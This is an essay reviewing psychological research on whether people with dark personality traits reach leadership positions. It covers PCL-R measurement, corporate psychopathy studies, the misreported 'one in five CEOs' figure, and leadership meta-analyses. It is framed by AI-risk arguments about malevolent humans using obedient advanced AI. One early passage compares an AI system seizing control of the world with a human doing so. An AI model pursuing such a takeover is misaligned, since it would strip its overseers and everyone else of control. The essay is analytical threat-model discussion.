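# Do People with Dark Personality Traits Rise to Power? The Psychological Evidence behind a Worry about Advanced AI

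## The argument about dark traits and power, and how the traits are measured

Dark traits are personality traits that dispose a person to pursue their own ends at other people's expense. Psychologists mostly study four of them: narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree. Researchers in management, politics and personality have asked whether people who score high on them are unusually common in leadership positions. Since 2020, people who study the risks of advanced AI have asked this too, because of an argument about what such a leader could do with the technology.

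Althaus and Baumann (2020) made that argument in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. A small number of people have clearly and highly elevated dark traits, and Althaus and Baumann call these people malevolent. They argue that such people often reach power, partly because they want it more than others do and partly because ruthlessness can help them get it, and that they do unusual harm once they have it. Advanced AI could then remove the limits on that harm. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that reliably obeyed him and technology that kept him from dying. Nobody would be left to restrain him, and his rule might never end. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay by Althaus and co-authors, extends the worry to fanatics, arguing that the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully obeys the wrong person.

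The authors treat it as plain that malevolent people have ruled countries, but they say only that such people "might even be overrepresented" among leaders. They concede that historians and journalists may look harder for cruelty in rulers who caused disasters and overlook it in rulers who did good. They also grant that extremist ideologies have plausibly shaped history much more than the personalities of individuals have. They reply that an ideology still leaves its leader many choices, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did far less harm. That is a fair point, though the Soviet Union they inherited was also different from the one Stalin took over. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is similarly cautious and calls the size of the problem unclear.

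In *What is malevolence?* (2024), Althaus and two co-authors go further and expect people in power, including whoever ends up controlling very powerful AI, to be "substantially more likely than the general population to behave malevolently". They argue that most dark traits come with a desire for power, that narcissists make a good first impression, and that people with few scruples can use a wider range of tactics. They admit that there is little direct data on leaders and that much of their argument is reasoning from first principles.

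The stronger claim is also slightly different. In 2020, "malevolent" meant having highly elevated traits. The 2024 essay defines malevolence more loosely, as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or fail to value it, and its claim about the powerful is about how they behave. Leaders with average personalities could still fit that claim if holding office made them behave malevolently. The essay lists how far power has this effect as an open question.

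Part of the 2024 argument is that the risk would be real even if the people who controlled advanced AI were only as malevolent as the public. The authors cite a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, in which nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Some respondents were surely joking or venting, as the authors acknowledge, and agreeing with a statement is very different from acting on it.

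In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, asks whether it would be worse for an AI system to seize control of the world or for a person to seize it using AI. He argues that it would be a mistake to picture that person as a randomly chosen human, because people vary enormously in how decent they are and only someone prepared to override everybody else would make the attempt. People willing to try are therefore more likely than others to have dark traits.

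This argument does not depend on companies or parties promoting callous people, so evidence about ordinary managers bears on it only indirectly. Its weakest assumption is that people who seize power tend to have dark traits. A person might also seize power out of conviction, or out of fear that a rival will do so first, and nobody has measured how common such motives would be. Davidson himself raises a different doubt. People with dark traits often treat others badly because they gain something from it, and a ruler with total security and material abundance would have less to gain. This doubt does not apply to sadism or revenge, where the aim is to cause harm.

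### The four traits and their common core

Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with entitlement and a need for admiration. Machiavellianism combines a cynical view of other people with a habit of manipulating them strategically. Psychopathy covers callousness, lack of guilt, manipulativeness and boldness. Most instruments measure these together with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Sadism is pleasure in causing or watching suffering. The first three traits make up the "dark triad", and adding sadism gives the "dark tetrad".

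People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, which suggests a shared core. The psychologist Morten Moshagen and his colleagues named it the Dark Factor, or D, in 2018. *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* repeats their definition of D as a general tendency to maximise one's own utility while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing losses to others, together with beliefs that serve as justification. Utility includes money, success and feelings such as the pleasure of being superior to someone. The beliefs matter for recognising such a person in politics, because someone high in D will usually have a story in which they are in the right.

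Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, note a rival view that the dark core is just the low end of an older trait, Honesty-Humility, which would make the new concept unnecessary. The choice of label makes little difference to the question of who reaches power.

### The Psychopathy Checklist and the problem of self-control

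The best-known instrument for psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed in work with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institution's files, and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present). Totals run from 0 to 40. Eighteen of the items fall into four parts, which *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, lists in full:

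- interpersonal: superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation;
- affective: lack of remorse, shallow emotions, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility;
- lifestyle: proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, lack of realistic long-term goals;
- antisocial: poor control of behaviour, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked conditional release, a varied criminal record.

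The interpersonal and affective items together form Factor 1, the core of the personality. The lifestyle and antisocial items form Factor 2, which is closer to a record of a disorderly life. (The two leftover items, on promiscuity and short-lived marriages, belong to neither.)

Researchers usually count a total score of 30 or more as psychopathy, but this cutoff is a convention. *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity* mentions a proposal to use 25 in Europe. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* reports that 4.2% of a cohort of young violent offenders counted as psychopathic at a cutoff of 30, and 15.2% at 25. Any reported percentage of psychopaths among bosses also depends heavily on the cutoff.

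The scoring creates a bigger difficulty for the study of leaders. A person who lies, charms, manipulates and feels no remorse, but who plans ahead and has never been in trouble, could score the full 2 on all eight items of Factor 1 and still total only 16. Full marks on the two leftover items would raise that only to 20.

Althaus and Baumann most fear callous people with good self-control. Callous people who are impulsive tend to get arrested or fired, but those with self-control have no reason to see a therapist, commit no crime that anyone can prove, and can stay pleasant for as long as it is useful. Some research supports the idea that people can be callous without being impulsive. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes* (2023) treats psychopathy as a combination of "meanness" and "disinhibition", of which only meanness is directed against other people. In *Climbing the Dark Ladder*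 (2025), the drive for status that the dark triad traits share seemed to be associated with assertive extraversion and antagonism, but not with impulsivity. The offenders in the violent cohort averaged less than 1 point out of 8 on the interpersonal items, so studies of prisoners may include few smooth manipulators.

The number of people who combine high callousness with low impulsiveness is unknown. *What is malevolence?* takes some reassurance from the tendency of callousness and impulsiveness to occur together, since impulsive antisocial behaviour leads more often to prison or homelessness than to high office. The argument is also hard to test, because if the most dangerous people are those who escape detection, a study that finds few of them can always be explained away.

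### Why questionnaires are easy to fake

Interviewing people and reading their files takes time, so most research on dark traits relies on questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. One standard scale includes the item "Watching a fistfight excites me." Anyone applying for a senior job can easily tell which answer is safe. Navas and colleagues describe faking as the product of capability, motivation and opportunity, and a clever manipulator in a selection process has all three. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) reports that faking changes people's rank order as well as their average score, so an employer cannot correct for it by changing every score by the same amount.

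Dishonest answers are less of a problem in anonymous research surveys, because respondents lose nothing by being honest. But the results still depend on how well respondents know themselves. *What is malevolence?* cites a study of 91 organisational leaders whose self-reported psychopathy scores correlated at only 0.26 with their subordinates' ratings of them. Inaccurate self-reports could bias the results in either direction. Leaders who play down their callousness would make the link between dark traits and rank look weaker than it is, while narcissists who exaggerate their rank would make it look stronger.

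Navas and colleagues tried to get around the problem by hiding five dark-trait questions inside a science-fiction game, which 395 Spanish workers played. The scores correlated with dishonesty and misconduct at work in the expected direction, though the researchers think the test could predict better. All the measures of misconduct were questionnaires.

### Three claims that need different evidence

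Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that could each be true without the others: that dark traits are more common among leaders than in the general population, that dark traits help people rise to power, and that holding power makes people behave worse.

To find out whether dark traits are more common among leaders, researchers need to give the same test, with the same cut-off, to a representative sample of leaders and a comparable sample of everyone else, which is difficult. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues, on which *What is malevolence?* draws, pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults. It estimated the rate of psychopathy in the general population at 4.5% across all instruments, but at 1.2% using the PCL-R. In samples from certain professions the rate was 12.9%, but those professions included advertising workers and purchasing staff as well as managers and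 executives, so the figure is at best suggestive about leaders. Paul Babiak and Robert Hare's ratings of corporate managers are the best-known attempt at a more direct count.

If a good study found that executives were twice as likely as other adults to score above some threshold for dark traits, then a person above that threshold would be about twice as likely as the average adult to be an executive. But this wouldn't show that the traits helped anyone become an executive. Elevated dark traits are more common among men, for instance, so a company that favoured men for unrelated reasons would end up with more executives who have these traits, even if it didn't reward the traits themselves.

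To show that dark traits help people rise, researchers need to measure personality before careers diverge and then follow who gets promoted, comparing people of the same sex, education and ability. They should also separate wanting power from being given it. In *Corruptible*, the political scientist Brian Klaas describes a 2007 study in which researchers advertised for volunteers in two ways. People who answered an advertisement for "a psychology study of prison life" scored far higher on abusive and power-hungry traits than people who answered one that didn't mention prison. This difference came from who chose to volunteer, before anyone had been selected.

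Klaas also reports that the kind of people an institution attracts depends on the institution. Students rolled a die 42 times for money and reported their own scores. In India, where he describes the civil service as corrupt, students who cheated were more likely to plan to join it, while in Denmark honest students were. If that holds more widely, there may be no single answer to whether dark traits lead to power.

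Testing whether power makes people worse requires experiments that assign power at random, or measurements of the same people before and after they take office. Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, tried to separate the effects of power and personality in five studies with 1,366 participants. They studied dominance, a forceful and coercive way of getting influence that is related to the dark traits but distinct from them. In one study, 179 employees reported the total of five virtual die throws. The program always produced 12, and anyone who claimed 14 or more could go on to better-paid work. About 35% cheated. Employees with power at work were more dominant than the rest and cheated more often, but once the analysis took dominance into account, power no longer predicted cheating to a statistically significant degree.

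Kim and Guinote conclude that the link between power and dishonesty may come from who seeks power, but the result is less decisive than that suggests. The estimated effect of power shrank only from 0.36 to 0.30, though it was no longer statistically significant. In two further studies, they assigned power at random, in one case a week after measuring dominance, and found inconsistent effects on dishonesty. Having authority over a fellow student for an hour is also a poor model of being head of state for twenty years.

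### Getting the job and doing it well

Studies of leaders also differ in what they count as success. Leadership emergence means being chosen for a leadership position or seeming suited to one. Leadership effectiveness means how well a person performs in that position, judged by ratings or results. Different qualities help with each. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* (2024) links emergence with traits that help a person get ahead of others, such as extraversion. Emergence is also measured in more than one way. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator* (2021) cites a meta-analysis in which psychopathy was associated with the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with whether their peers saw them as informal leaders.

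The worry about dark traits and power is primarily about emergence, meaning who gets into power. A finding that callous managers run bad teams doesn't refute it, and makes it worse if those managers keep being promoted. Effectiveness matters when someone has the authority to remove a leader who performs badly. Boards and voters can do that, at least in principle, and narcissists do tend to fall out of favour once people have seen enough of them. A dictator's subjects may see the same faults just as clearly but have no way to act on them.

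## Ratings of managers inside companies

The popular picture of the corporate psychopath owes a lot to Paul Babiak, an industrial psychologist who advises companies on their managers. *Snakes in Suits*, a 2006 book for general readers that he wrote with Hare, describes how he met his first one. A firm had hired Babiak to help a project team whose work was getting worse. Some of the team thought one member was a creative leader. Others said privately that he bullied people, turned up late to meetings and blamed everyone else for work he hadn't done. The personnel department discovered that he had lied on his résumé, and the security department found that he was taking home valuable company supplies. Before local managers acted on any of this, their superiors broke up the team and gave the man his boss's job. Babiak later scored him on a short screening version of the PCL-R. His total came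 close to the cutoff for psychopathy, with high scores for manipulation and callousness and moderate ones for impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

Babiak and Hare used cases like this to describe a psychopath's typical career. Getting hired is easy, because charm helps in interviews and a confident liar can tailor a résumé to the job. More senior posts have vaguer requirements, and interviewers filling them rely more on gut feeling. Once hired, the psychopath uses the first few months, when newcomers can approach almost anyone, to work out who has information, expertise or influence. Babiak and Hare call the useful people "pawns". One example is Chuck, a respected specialist who secretly does much of his friend Dan's work and excuses Dan's temper as an artistic streak.

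Senior executives become the psychopath's "patrons" and, because they see him rarely and always at his best, dismiss complaints from people who see him every day. Auditors and personnel staff often have suspicions but can't get top management to listen. Eventually the psychopath takes a patron's job. Babiak and Hare think this strategy works best in fast-changing companies with few rules, and doubt that psychopaths would do well in a traditional bureaucracy.

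The book is much better evidence of how such a career could happen than of how often it does. According to the preface, the "snakes" are composites drawn from published reports, the news media and Babiak and Hare's own research. Many of the real cases reached Babiak because employees felt a colleague had victimised them, or because executives told him stories from work after his talks. Such cases include few psychopaths who failed early and few charming, ambitious people who turned out to be harmless. Babiak and Hare admit that predatory deception is extremely hard to distinguish, in its early stages, from the ordinary wish to make a good impression.

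Babiak's explanation of corporate psychopaths' success also makes his account hard to test. In the Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy interview *Ask the Corporate Psychopathy Expert* (2021), he dismisses their apparent achievements as "smoke and mirrors". If good results count as part of the deception, no performance record could show that he is wrong about someone. But he also says in the interview that most bad managers are not psychopaths and that many simply lack training.

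### The study of 203 managers and professionals

Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, used cases from Babiak's consulting work to study 203 people in seven US companies, which had from 150 to more than 40,000 employees worldwide. The companies had picked all 203 for management development programmes and regarded 42% of them as "high potential", meaning likely to rise much further. The group included 45 professionals who managed nobody, 51 vice-presidents and 21 chief executives or presidents of companies or divisions.

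Babiak interviewed each of them, watched them at work and talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. In some cases he gathered information for up to two years. He then scored the PCL-R himself. Two items, on revoked conditional release and on varied criminal offences, did not apply to this group, so the researchers dropped them and scaled the total from the other 18 to the usual 40-point range.

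Most of the 203 managers had almost no psychopathic traits. Their mean score was 3.64, compared with about 22 for male offenders, and four out of five scored between 0 and 3. But eight people, or 3.9%, scored 30 or more. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 8%. The interval also assumes that the 203 were a random sample of a larger group of managers, which they were not.

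The researchers had no large community sample with full PCL-R scores, so they converted the managers' scores to the 24-point scale of the screening version and compared them with an existing community sample. Some researchers treat 13 points on that scale as a sign of possible psychopathy. In the corporate group, 5.9% reached that score, compared with 1.2% of the community sample. The shares that reached 18 points, which is equivalent to 30 on the full scale, were 3% and 0.2%. Although the corporate group had a larger share of high scorers, its mean score was slightly lower, at 2.17 compared with 2.67.

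The 3% figure is odd because a score of 30 converts to exactly 18, so the share should still be 3.9%. The paper does not explain the difference of about two people.

The eight high scorers also don't quite match the people Althaus and Baumann fear most, who are callous but have good self-control. A scaled score of 30 required 27 of the 36 available points, and a person could get at most 20 points from items outside the lifestyle and antisocial groups. Each of the eight must therefore have scored at least 7 points for things like impulsivity, irresponsibility and early behaviour problems. The study may have missed callous managers with orderly lives, and the published figures don't show how many there were.

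### Charm, poor reviews and rank

In the study, psychopathy scores had essentially no relationship with a person's level in the company (a correlation of 0.02) or with whether the company regarded them as high potential. Popular accounts usually leave out the result on rank. *Workplace psychopathy* (Fradera, 2013), a digest for the British Psychological Society, even reports the opposite, that high scorers tended to hold higher positions.

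This mistake is easy to make because the original paper concludes that most of the high scorers held "high-ranking executive positions". Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, the paper lists two vice-presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors and one person in another management post, but no chief executive or president. Vice-presidents made up a quarter of the whole sample, so two out of nine is about what one would expect if psychopathy made no difference.

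For roughly two-thirds of the participants, the companies also had anonymous ratings from people who worked with them and a performance appraisal, usually by their immediate boss. People with higher psychopathy scores got better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27). They got worse ratings for management style (−0.49) and especially for being a team player (−0.71), and worse performance appraisals (−0.41). The nine highest scorers were rated better than other people only on communication, and worse on everything else, including creativity and strategic thinking.

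Babiak and colleagues think charm got these people into the development programmes and protected them from the consequences of bad reviews. This is plausible, because the companies had chosen all nine for development even though high scorers tended to have poor appraisals. But during the study the companies put two high scorers on probation, and both men responded with legal action. The companies also dismissed two people for poor performance, but neither had a high score.

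These findings don't show that psychopathy speeds up promotion. The researchers studied people companies had already selected, at a single point in their careers. They had no data on rejected applicants or employees passed over for selection, so they couldn't tell whether callous people were more or less likely to get that far. Among the people they studied, high scorers had not risen higher than the others.

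Selection could also explain part of the link between psychopathy and good communication. Suppose psychopathy makes people worse at their jobs, as the meta-analysis in Hedrih's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (2026) suggests. The high scorers who still got picked would then tend to be unusually good communicators, even if psychopaths in general communicate no better than other people.

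The correlations also mostly reflect differences among people who are far from psychopathic. Because 80% of the group scored between 0 and 3, the correlations largely compare managers who showed no psychopathic traits with managers who showed slight signs of one or two.

### How far to trust the 3.9%

The study depends on Babiak's judgement. He knew each person's position and reputation when he scored them, and nobody scored them a second time, though he discussed some of the cases with Hare. The researchers acknowledge the risk of bias. They report that scores on different items agreed very closely, but a rater who decides early that someone is a psychopath would produce the same agreement.

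The result for team players has a similar weakness. The companies collected their ratings separately, but Babiak based his scores partly on conversations with participants' bosses, colleagues and subordinates, so some of the same complaints may have influenced both.

The seven companies had all hired Babiak as a consultant, and part of his work was helping teams with falling morale. Firms that need this kind of help may have more difficult managers than most. The comparison with the community sample is also rough. Other researchers rated that sample directly on the shorter scale, and they had not known their subjects for as long as Babiak had known his, so he may have had more chances to catch people lying.

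A better benchmark for the 3.9% is 1.2%, the pooled estimate by Sanz-García and colleagues of psychopathy in the general population when researchers used the PCL-R. The difference is too large for chance alone to explain, but it depends on very few people. If Babiak overrated four of the eight, the share falls to 2%, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference. Babiak's study gives some reason to think that psychopathy is more common among rising managers than in the public, but it is weak support for any particular multiple, such as the claim that managers are four times as likely to be psychopaths.

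### The claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath

A much higher figure reached the news in 2016. The Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says* reported that 21% of 261 supply chain management professionals had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits, and compared this share to that in prisons. The forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks did the research with Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom. *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?*, an article on the trade website Procurious, puts the number at 55 people and explains that the study was a questionnaire survey.

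The participants worked in supply chains, but the press soon wrongly reported the 21% as a figure for chief executives. Iowa State University (2018) quotes the headline "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath, study finds" in an account of researchers who examined such claims and judged them overblown. In Fortune (2021), Croom gave a figure of 12% for senior corporate leaders. Big Think quoted that number but still repeated that one in five chief executives could be a psychopath.

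In 2017 the journal *Crime Psychology Review* retracted a review article by Fritzon and Brooks which suggested that as many as one in five corporate executives showed the hallmarks of a psychopath. According to Retraction Watch (2018), Fritzon said she had accidentally paraphrased another student's dissertation, thinking it was Brooks's. The problem she described concerned attribution, not the survey data, so the retraction doesn't settle whether the 21% figure is right.

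The questionnaire is a more serious problem. *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy* (Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues, 2020) describes a later comparison in which Brooks gave the same self-report test, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory–Revised, to three groups. He counted a score as clinically elevated if it was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the test's average. By this standard, 18.3% of 115 people from the community had elevated psychopathy, compared with 11.7% of 60 people in business and 9.1% of 44 offenders. Taken literally, these results mean that members of the public were twice as likely as offenders to be psychopaths.

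*Problem personalities in the workplace*, the 2016 chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues that Brooks and colleagues cite for high rates in business, used the same test. If the 21% rests on a similar cutoff, it is barely higher than the rate Brooks and colleagues found in the community. Such a cutoff also flags about 7% of any population whose scores follow a bell curve with the same average and spread as the test's norms. The 21% and the 1.2% from the PCL-R measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

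Scores on the test also rise with "fearless dominance", which includes social confidence and staying cool under pressure. The business group stood out from the other two on this trait, but the three groups did not differ on coldheartedness, which is closer to what makes a powerful person dangerous.

Questionnaire studies have also produced mixed results on whether psychopathy is linked to rank. Croom, Fritzon and Brooks (2021), in *Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships*, found a significant link between psychopathy and seniority. A 2014 study by Howe and colleagues, as summarised by Brooks and colleagues, found none among 55 people in New York's financial industry.

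### Six chief executives in fraud cases

Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring used the PCL-R to assess six chief executives whose companies were at the centre of huge fraud cases. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* (2022), a university summary of the study, lists them as Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco, Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, Calisto Tanzi of Parmalat and Thomas Middelhoff of Arcandor. Courts had convicted all of them except Fuld. All six scored above the population average, but none reached the threshold for psychopathy. Several should have reached it if psychopaths were behind most of the worst corporate wrongdoing.

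The researchers did see Machiavellian tendencies in all six men and strong narcissistic traits in two. They found no evidence of dark behaviour in the men's childhood or adolescence, and the men's dark tendencies seemed confined to work. Before the men took over, or early in their time in charge, the companies already had weak internal controls, flawed incentives and strong pressure to conform at the top. Stahl and his co-authors conclude that a badly run company encourages an executive to act on dark tendencies, and that the executive then makes the company worse.

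The PCL-R scores are less reassuring than they look, because a man with a respectable early life is unlikely to reach the threshold, however ruthlessly he behaves at fifty. The finding of Machiavellianism may be inflated, because anyone who knows that a man presided over a huge fraud will readily see him as manipulative. Because the researchers chose the six for their scandals, the results can't show how common such traits are among chief executives in general.

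## Questionnaire and career studies of who becomes a leader

Questionnaires are cruder than Babiak's PCL-R ratings, but researchers can give them to thousands of people, including many who never lead anyone. Several meta-analyses have pooled the results.

### Psychopathy

Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples on psychopathic tendencies and leadership. People with stronger tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective in the role. They were noticeably worse at transformational leadership, a style in which a leader inspires followers and helps them develop.

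The results differed between men and women. Among men, psychopathic tendencies were associated with a slightly better chance of becoming a leader and slightly higher effectiveness ratings. Among women, they were almost unrelated to becoming a leader and were associated with lower effectiveness ratings. In an article for the psychologists' society SPSP, Landay and Harms call this a double standard.

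The meta-analysis concludes that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown". But Landay and Harms write in the SPSP article that organisations are failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies at all. Both statements fit the data, because a correlation near zero means that the traits neither help much nor hinder someone in becoming a leader.

Any help that dark traits give people in becoming leaders may come mostly from boldness. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a community survey of 3,387 people, psychopathy scores correlated at 0.13 with the number of leadership positions people had held. Fearless dominance, the part of the score that covers confidence and calm, correlated at 0.15, and coldheartedness at only 0.05. Callousness alone therefore seems to do little to help people become leaders, though callous people who are also bold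 could still rise.

### Narcissism and Machiavellianism

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and leadership emergence, after correcting for measurement error. Twelve of the samples were undergraduates, and in many of the studies researchers put strangers in a group with no assigned leader and asked who had led the discussion. In the six samples of working adults, the correlation was 0.12.

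Narcissism correlated more strongly with being seen as a leader when the raters had known the person for less than a week (0.18) than when they had known the person for longer (0.09), although the confidence intervals overlap. If this difference is real, narcissism should help more in a job interview or an election campaign than in a promotion decided by close colleagues.

Extraversion accounts for narcissists' whole advantage in becoming leaders. Narcissists tend to be extraverted (a correlation of 0.55), and extraverts tend to emerge as leaders (0.33). If extraversion were the only link, narcissism would correlate with emerging as a leader at about 0.18, the product of those two figures, which is slightly more than the observed 0.16. When Grijalva and colleagues put both traits into one regression, the coefficient for narcissism fell from 0.16 to −0.03, so narcissists had no advantage over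 equally extraverted people who were not narcissists.

A group that chooses outgoing people will still end up with more narcissists than average among its leaders, even if nobody in the group likes narcissism. But the result suggests that organisations could remove narcissists' advantage by paying less attention to how outgoing a candidate is.

Narcissism had almost no correlation with leadership effectiveness (0.03 across 32 samples). More narcissistic leaders tended to rate their own leadership higher (0.29), but their supervisors did not (0.04). In six of the samples (1,713 people in total), supervisors gave the highest ratings to leaders with moderate narcissism, but the effect was small, and it was clear in only two of the six.

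Average effectiveness ratings can hide a lot of harm. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a meta-analysis from Virginia Tech, estimates a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership, based on 24 samples.

The same contrast appears for Machiavellianism. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Alexander Marbut, Harms and Credé of 163 samples with more than 510,000 participants. Findings on whether Machiavellians become leaders were inconsistent, and Marbut says they are no less likely than anyone else to do so. Subordinates of Machiavellian leaders reported far more abuse and burnout. Marbut says that bosses and peers tend not to know how vicious the worst of these leaders are, which fits Babiak and Hare's account of executives who see a manipulator only at his best.

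Some bosses may recognize dark traits in their subordinates and not mind them. In studies with more than 1,200 participants, Mercadante and colleagues (2026) found that managers who lead by dominance saw subordinates with these traits as useful for reaching the managers' own goals.

### What a weak correlation means at the top

A correlation as small as 0.10 has a larger effect when fewer people become leaders. Suppose a dark trait and success in rising to power each follow a bell curve, the correlation between them is 0.10, and the people with the highest success scores become leaders.

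If one person in ten becomes a leader, the leaders' average success score is about 1.75 standard deviations above the population mean. Their average on the trait is a tenth of that, or about 0.18 standard deviations. About 1.5% of the leaders score at least 2.33 standard deviations above the population mean on the trait, compared with 1% of the population.

If only one person in a million becomes a leader, leaders' average success score rises to about 4.95 and their average on the trait to about 0.49. People in the population's top 1% on the trait are then about 3.3 times as likely as the average person to become leaders, but they still make up only about 3.3% of leaders.

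The table gives the share of leaders from the top 1% for other correlations, including the 0.16 that Grijalva and colleagues found for narcissism.

| Correlation between trait and rising | One in ten becomes a leader | One in a million becomes a leader |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.16 | 1.9% | 6.0% |

When only one person in a million becomes a leader, a small change in the correlation between a trait and leadership has a large effect. Raising it from −0.10 to 0.10 makes people in the top 1% on that trait about 14 times as common among leaders. Few studies of ordinary workplaces are large enough to distinguish these two correlations with confidence.

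The calculation also assumes that each increase in the trait helps as much as the last. Landay and colleagues found small but consistent departures from this pattern for psychopathy. If a moderate amount of the trait helps a career and a large amount ruins it, people in the top 1% could be rarer among leaders than in the population, even though the overall correlation is positive.

The assumption that psychopathic traits follow a bell curve is also doubtful. Most people in Babiak's sample had almost none of these traits, and a handful had many. With such a skewed distribution, a correlation is weak evidence of how the extreme cases fare.

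The biggest assumption is that a correlation found in ordinary jobs also holds for the highest offices. Becoming a head of government is very different from becoming a shift supervisor, and ruthlessness could matter more in one than in the other. The one-in-a-million figures show the effect a weak correlation could have and are not estimates for real heads of state.

### Studies that measure personality first

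*When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of dark triad research in organisations, notes that most studies survey people only once and rely on what they report about themselves. If leaders score higher than other people on a dark trait in such a survey, the trait may have helped them rise, or power may have changed them.

*People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this problem by measuring personality before careers began. It studied disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. The trait overlaps with the dark traits, since disagreeable people also tend to deceive and manipulate others for their own gain, but it covers much ordinary unpleasantness too.

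Their first study followed 457 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire as undergraduate or MBA students at three US universities between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, on average 14 years later, they reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. The more extraverted students later had more power (a standardised coefficient of 0.25). Disagreeableness did not detectably predict power (0.045, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14).

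A second study of 214 other former students gave nearly the same results, with 0.24 for extraversion and 0.02 for disagreeableness. This time 540 coworkers also rated the participants' power, so the finding doesn't depend on the participants' own accounts. In both studies the result held for men and women, and in organisations with a harsh and selfish culture, where we might expect disagreeable people to do best.

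The second study also suggests why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less caring and helpful, which was associated with having less. For each standard deviation of disagreeableness, the estimated gain in power from aggression was 0.11 standard deviations and the estimated loss from poor relationships was 0.16, so the two roughly cancelled out.

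This explanation is less certain than the main finding. The ratings of behaviour and power come from the same survey, so people may have been aggressive because they had power, rather than gained power by being aggressive. Participants also named the coworkers who rated them, and may have left out those they had treated badly.

The data from Anderson and colleagues support a narrower claim than their statement that nasty people reach the top as often as nice ones. The participants were about 38 on average and had attended selective universities, and few can have been near the top of a large organisation or at the extreme end of the trait. The confidence intervals in both studies also include 0.10, so the results can't rule out the small advantage in the worked example. They do count against any large advantage in ordinary careers, and equally against the idea that workplaces filter such people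 out.

Anderson and colleagues' own data offer little support for their suggestion that power itself may be what makes powerful people behave badly. When they measured personality again in 2018, disagreeableness still had no relationship with power. If power had made people much more disagreeable, the powerful participants should have scored higher by then, unless they didn't notice or admit the change. Kim and Guinote's experiments didn't consistently support the idea either.

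*What is malevolence?* describes a German study that gives more support to a link between narcissism and leadership. Leckelt and colleagues surveyed 1,526 adults in 2013 and again in 2015. They separated narcissistic admiration (seeking praise by promoting oneself) from narcissistic rivalry (putting other people down to protect one's own standing). People high in admiration were somewhat more likely to be supervising others two years later (a standardised coefficient of 0.13), but rivalry didn't predict this.

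The two studies agree more than they seem to. Admiration resembles the outgoing, confident behaviour that helped Anderson's extraverts. Rivalry is closer to disagreeableness, and neither of these hostile traits gave an advantage. However, the German participants reported their own supervisory roles, and people who enjoy praise may be quicker to describe themselves as supervisors.

### Candidates for political office

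The traits that help people rise in politics may differ from those that help in a company. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly show whether disagreeableness helps people win elections, though he expected that disagreeable politicians might struggle to keep the alliances they need.

The most direct questionnaire evidence in *What is malevolence?* comes from Maier and colleagues (2022), who gave candidates for German state parliaments a six-item version of the Dark Factor scale. The candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a scale from 1 to 5. Younger, more right-leaning or more ideologically extreme candidates scored higher than the others.

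That gap is large, but it may not be real, because students are a poor comparison group. Candidates and students differ in age, sex and occupation, all of which could affect their scores. The student figures also come from a separate study by Bader and colleagues. People agree more readily with some statements than with others, so two groups' averages are comparable only if both answered the same items under similar conditions.

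Faking probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction. A politician has more to lose than a student by admitting to callousness, even in an anonymous survey, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one. A better study would compare candidates with citizens of the same age, sex and education.

Even a fair comparison of that kind would show only who stands for office. To find out whether parties and voters favour dark traits, researchers would have to compare candidates who won with similar candidates who lost. It is also hard to tell from an average how many candidates had extreme scores.

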